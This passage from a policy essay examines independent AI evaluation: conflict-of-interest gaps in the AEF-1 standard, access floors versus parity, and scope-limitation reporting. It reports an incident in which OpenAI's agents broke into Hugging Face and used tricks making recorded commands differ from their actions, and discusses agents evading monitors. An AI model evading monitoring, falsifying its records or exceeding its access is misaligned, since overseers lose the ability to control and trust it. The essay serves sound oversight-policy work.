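The Forum's letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to standardise such terms. AEF-1, which the Forum wrote, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. The standard changes evaluators' incentives more than developers', because evaluators have to state their conflicts of interest in a form that readers can compare.

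Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that an evaluator could answer every question truthfully and still not be independent. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors." An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

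METR's checklists have already omitted contributors' ties to the companies being assessed. Its assessment of research speed at Anthropic recorded "No" for the relevant item despite one evaluator's job talks with the company. METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it to. Bak-Coleman also found that METR's checklist for its report on OpenAI and three other companies did not show that one contributor had recently worked at OpenAI.

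AEF-1 also requires that the developer under evaluation have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but according to Bak-Coleman it doesn't explicitly ban control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now examines OpenAI's models. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A takeover offer creates the same problem as a job offer but involves much more money.

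Most of these gaps are easy to close. The checklist could cover the last four years, current negotiations, and the evaluator's owners and donors. The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to fix, because nearly every evaluator hopes to be invited back and readers would learn little from its disclosure. Giving evaluators a legal right to return would help more than disclosure.

### One claim under three rules

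Several of these designs work better if the evaluation starts from a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The claim then determines what evidence is needed, so the two sides have less room to argue about what access is necessary.

Suppose a developer says that its AI agents have never tried to get around their monitors while working inside the company. This is close to one of the four claims that, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make to continue safely. The developer offers the evaluator black-box access to the finished model for 20 business days.

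If the rules require only that the model be tested, the developer has complied. The evaluator gives the model 2,000 simulated office tasks and sees no attempt to evade monitoring. It can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.15% on tasks like those. If the company's agents do a million such tasks a month, there could still be up to about 1,500 attempts. The more basic problem is that the developer's claim is about what earlier versions of the model did, and the evaluator has tested the final version. The evaluator reports that it found no evidence of evasion, and the developer announces that an independent evaluator has examined its claim.

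An access floor helps only if it covers the evidence the evaluator needs. A floor limited to helpful-only models, fine-tuning and activations would let the evaluator examine the finished model much more closely, but it would not provide any record of what happened inside the company. Under a parity rule, the evaluator would have the same access as the company's own investigators, including access to the agents' logs, the monitoring system and the staff who review its alerts.

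The records may be incomplete or false. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they found that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents had used tricks that could make the recorded commands differ from what they did. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the incident began. So an honest conclusion under parity might be that the evaluator found no attempts in 90% of the records and could not examine the rest. If it did find an attempt, it could say the claim was false.

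Now suppose there is no floor, but the evaluator must report scope limitations. The evaluator asks for the logs, the developer refuses, and the evaluator has to disclaim an opinion because nothing it can do with the finished model would settle the claim. The developer can no longer truthfully say that an evaluator supported the claim. The public still doesn't know whether the agents tried to evade their monitors, but it learns that the developer withheld the logs needed to check. If a disclaimer blocked the release or raised the developer's insurance premium, the developer might reconsider.

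The developer could also change its claim to say that its monitors "detected no attempts," which would be true even if the monitors were switched off. An evaluator should therefore be able to reject a claim as too narrow to be useful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a broader doubt about verification, because companies don't usually make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A law could require the claims, but it couldn't supply the missing measurement methods. For now, evaluators may have to spend some time looking for problems that no claim covers, which is another reason to prefer parity to a list of evidence for each claim.

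### Objections and replies

**The most serious practical problem is that there aren't enough evaluators.** The Hugging Face investigation covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days on site but needed six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in credits. They still couldn't query the model involved, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If a law suddenly required work like this at every large developer, unqualified firms would take on what qualified evaluators couldn't.

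A legislature could start with the few developers whose models pose the most risk, and let evaluators form consortia so that a small specialist could contribute without running the whole audit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest contract templates and shared methods to save time, and expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators. That seems likely over several years. In the meantime, a scope-limitation rule would need few extra staff, since an evaluator can report a refusal in an afternoon.

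**Fixed lists go out of date quickly.** A list written in 2023 would probably have missed evaluation awareness, the reason Apollo Research (2026) gave in May for seeking deeper access. Parity deals with much of this problem, and a regulator could update the fixed part every year. Some of the list is still worth keeping, because a developer can contest a general phrase more easily than a named item.

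**The rules would produce paperwork instead of inquiry.** Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise," and the gaps in AEF-1 show how. They propose an "auditor of auditors," modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. It could examine a sample of evaluations in detail. It could also test evaluators on models with planted flaws, as researchers have already done in experiments. An evaluator that filled in every form but missed every flaw would then have to explain why. Planted flaws are an imperfect guide to real ones, so the board would need to review real cases too.

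**Access is not evidence.** This objection comes from the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to ensure that the results of outside access are useful. An evaluator can spend months in a developer's office and produce nothing that supports a conclusion. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis suggests asking what any evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. Batalis gives the example of a biology paper that finds less of a protein in treated cells and reports that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. The researchers measured only the amount of protein, and the cells might have produced just as much but broken it down faster.

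The same gap can exist between an evaluator's data and its conclusion. A monitor that flags 80% of planted misbehaviour may catch a much smaller share of the misbehaviour that agents try to hide. Staff who say in interviews that they review every alert may be describing the policy rather than what they actually do. More access would let an evaluator check both, but only if it thought to do so.

So the objection holds for access floors on their own, but it is weaker against a floor combined with a duty to explain how the evidence supports each conclusion. In the example of the monitored agents, that duty would still require an evaluator with full access to the logs to report the missing 10%. Without the logs, even a highly skilled evaluator could not have tested the claim.
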